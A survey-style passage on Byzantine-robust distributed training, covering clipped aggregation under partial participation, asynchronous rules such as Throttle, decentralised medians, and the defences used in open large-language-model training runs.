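A server with thousands of workers usually samples a few in each round, and by chance most of a sample can be corrupted. If five of 20 workers are corrupted and the server samples four at random, it picks at least three corrupted ones in about 3% of rounds, so the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 96%. If the aggregation rule lets through vectors of any length, one such round is enough to ruin the model.

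In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues limit the harm of such rounds with a method called Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. The server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds, each sampled worker computes the gradient of the same batch at the new model and at the previous one, and sends the difference Δ_i. The server clips the differences, combines them with a robust rule F and adds the result to g:

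g ← g + F(clip_λ(Δ_i) for the sampled workers)

The radius λ is proportional to the distance the model just moved. This works because, for a smooth loss, the gradient can change by at most L times that distance. If L is 10 and the model moved by 0.01, an honest worker's gradient difference has length at most 0.1. The main proof sets λ to twice this limit, 0.2, so clipping leaves honest differences unchanged when the workers do not compress them. A corrupted majority can shift g by at most a fixed multiple of λ, which shrinks as training settles and the steps get shorter.

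Errors in g would still build up over many rounds, so with a small probability p the server samples a larger group of workers, requests their full gradients and replaces g with a robust aggregate of them. This larger group must always have an honest majority, so it needs at least 11 members if five workers are corrupted. In the other, more frequent rounds, the method can tolerate a corrupted majority among the sampled workers.

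When honest workers hold the same data, the squared gradient length falls like 1/K over K rounds, with no permanent error. When their data differ, the bound on the permanent error grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so making the large rounds rarer weakens the guarantee.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against the "shift-back" attack described earlier, in which corrupted workers wait until they are a majority of those sampled and then each send the difference between the starting model and the current one. They used a logistic regression problem with 15 honest and five corrupted workers, sampled 20% of the workers in each round and applied the coordinate-wise median with bucketing. Without clipping, training stayed near its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution for every clipping multiplier they tried between 0.01 and 10, although poor choices slowed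 it down.

They also adapted the idea to worker momentum. The server clips each sampled worker's deviation from the previous aggregate before applying the robust rule. If that rule is a plain average, this is exactly one step of centred clipping, with a radius that depends on how far the model last moved. In MNIST tests with 20 workers, five of them corrupted and each holding different data, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median withstood the shift-back attack only with clipping. This version has no convergence proof. Shift-back is easy to spot, and a corrupted majority that sent carefully aimed vectors just within the radius would be a harder test.

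In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), the server stores the latest momentum from every worker and applies the robust rule to all n vectors, including those of workers it did not sample. The corrupted share of the rule's input therefore always matches the true share of corrupted workers. Storing these vectors takes memory, as with the per-worker estimates of error feedback, and some of them are out of date. If the server samples a fifth of the workers in each round, the stored momentum of an unsampled worker is five rounds old on average.

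### When workers report at different times

In asynchronous SGD, the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. Centred clipping suits this better than medians or Krum do, because its formula splits into separate contributions:

v + (1/n) Σ clip_τ(x_i − v) = (1/n) Σ [v + clip_τ(x_i − v)]

The server can apply each bracket as soon as message x_i arrives if it already knows v and τ. In September 2026, Otsuka and colleagues generalised this to any rule that processes messages one at a time using side information such as a centre. They also proved the result described earlier, that no rule of this form is robust without side information.

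Clipping does not stop a fast worker from flooding the server with messages. Their method, Throttle, therefore divides training into rounds and reduces the weight of repeated messages:

1. A worker's first message in a round goes through centred clipping and gets a weight of 1/n. The centre comes from the first messages of the previous round.
2. Further messages from the same worker are clipped around zero and get weights of 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for some q above 1.
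3. Once every worker has reported, the server discards unfinished work and restarts everyone from the current model.

One worker's total weight in a round is therefore at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With 25 workers and q = 26, this limit is 0.08, twice a worker's normal share. A smaller q makes better use of fast workers but weakens the protection. In a test without corrupted workers, q = 1.1 converged fastest of the values tried, but it would let one worker have a total weight of up to about 10.

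The guarantee includes a permanent error of order f²G²/(q − 1)², where G is the greatest possible length of an honest gradient. This error remains even when all workers have the same data and compute exact gradients. With f = 5 corrupted workers, it is 0.04G² at q = 26 and G² at q = 6. The squared length of the gradient can never exceed G², so at q = 6 the result guarantees nothing.

In the algorithm as printed, a round ends only when every worker has reported, so a corrupted worker can prolong it indefinitely by never reporting. The other workers' weights then shrink towards zero and training stalls. A practical version would need a time limit on each round.

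Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them corrupted. Throttle stayed accurate in flooding attacks where corrupted workers sent up to 94% of all messages, and it did well against the standard attacks except inner-product manipulation. That attack cut its accuracy to about 60%, while two earlier asynchronous methods with momentum reached 94% and 96%. Throttle has no worker momentum, and adding it is difficult because the gradients are out of date when they arrive.

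### How large the tests were

Most of these experiments used 11 to 25 workers. Gorbunov and colleagues also ran BTARD on 64 machines and found it remained efficient. The largest model in these tests was ALBERT-large, and many of the others were small networks for recognising digits.

Robust aggregation without a server can handle far more participants if it uses a rule other than centred clipping. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) used an approximate coordinate-wise median instead, in tests with up to a million participants, and its guarantee holds when up to a quarter of them are corrupted. The protocol approximates the median by repeatedly counting how many values lie below a trial number. Participants send encrypted yes-or-no answers, which small committees add up, so a false answer changes a count by only one. Finding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 such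 counts for each parameter.

### What open language-model training uses instead

In 2025, *Go With The Flow* (2025) described work on training large language models in a decentralised setting with Byzantine nodes as "non-existent". This was an overstatement, since a run with open participation had already taken place, but that run and its successors relied mainly on other defences:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | How the system combined updates |
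|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | 15 selected per round | Scored updates and used the best |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 16.9 per round on average, at least 70 in all | Scored and rescaled updates, then averaged them |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributor machines | Verified software, then took a weighted average |

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes the first run and its scoring system, Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues also used Gauntlet in the second run. They checked whether each update lowered the loss, and they compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data to catch people who copied someone else's update. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9.

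Covenant-72B did use error feedback, on a far larger model than any in the controlled tests. Each participant trained for 30 steps on its own, sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries of the resulting change, and carried the rest forward. With 2-bit rounding, this reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 146. The rescaling limits only the length of an update, so protection against harmful directions depends on the scoring. The run is good evidence that error feedback works at this scale, but weaker evidence about security, because nobody knows how many participants were hostile or how hard they tried.

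In the third run, Avraham and colleagues let only their own machines compute the averages. Contributors sent their copies of the weights, and each copy counted in proportion to the number of examples its sender had processed. This prevents contributors from falsifying the averaging, but a weighted average does not limit the effect of bad weights from a machine that has passed the software check.

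Pluralis-8B was also pipeline-parallel, so contributors exchanged intermediate values that centred clipping of gradients does not protect. *SENTINEL* checks such values with trusted machines between the stages. These machines keep a running average of the values that pass through, flag messages too far from it, and ban workers that are flagged repeatedly. The running average serves as the centre, as in centred clipping, but *SENTINEL* uses it to detect bad workers instead of to shorten their messages. It trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers, some of them malicious.

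In October 2026, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still listed as an open question whether rules such as the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees at the scale of large language models. The same doubt applies to centred clipping. Its error bound depends indirectly on the number of parameters, because it is proportional to ρ², the squared distance between honest messages, which adds up the squared differences in every parameter. If the noise per parameter stays the same, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters has a ρ² 1,000 times as large, and attackers can deviate correspondingly further without standing out from honest workers.
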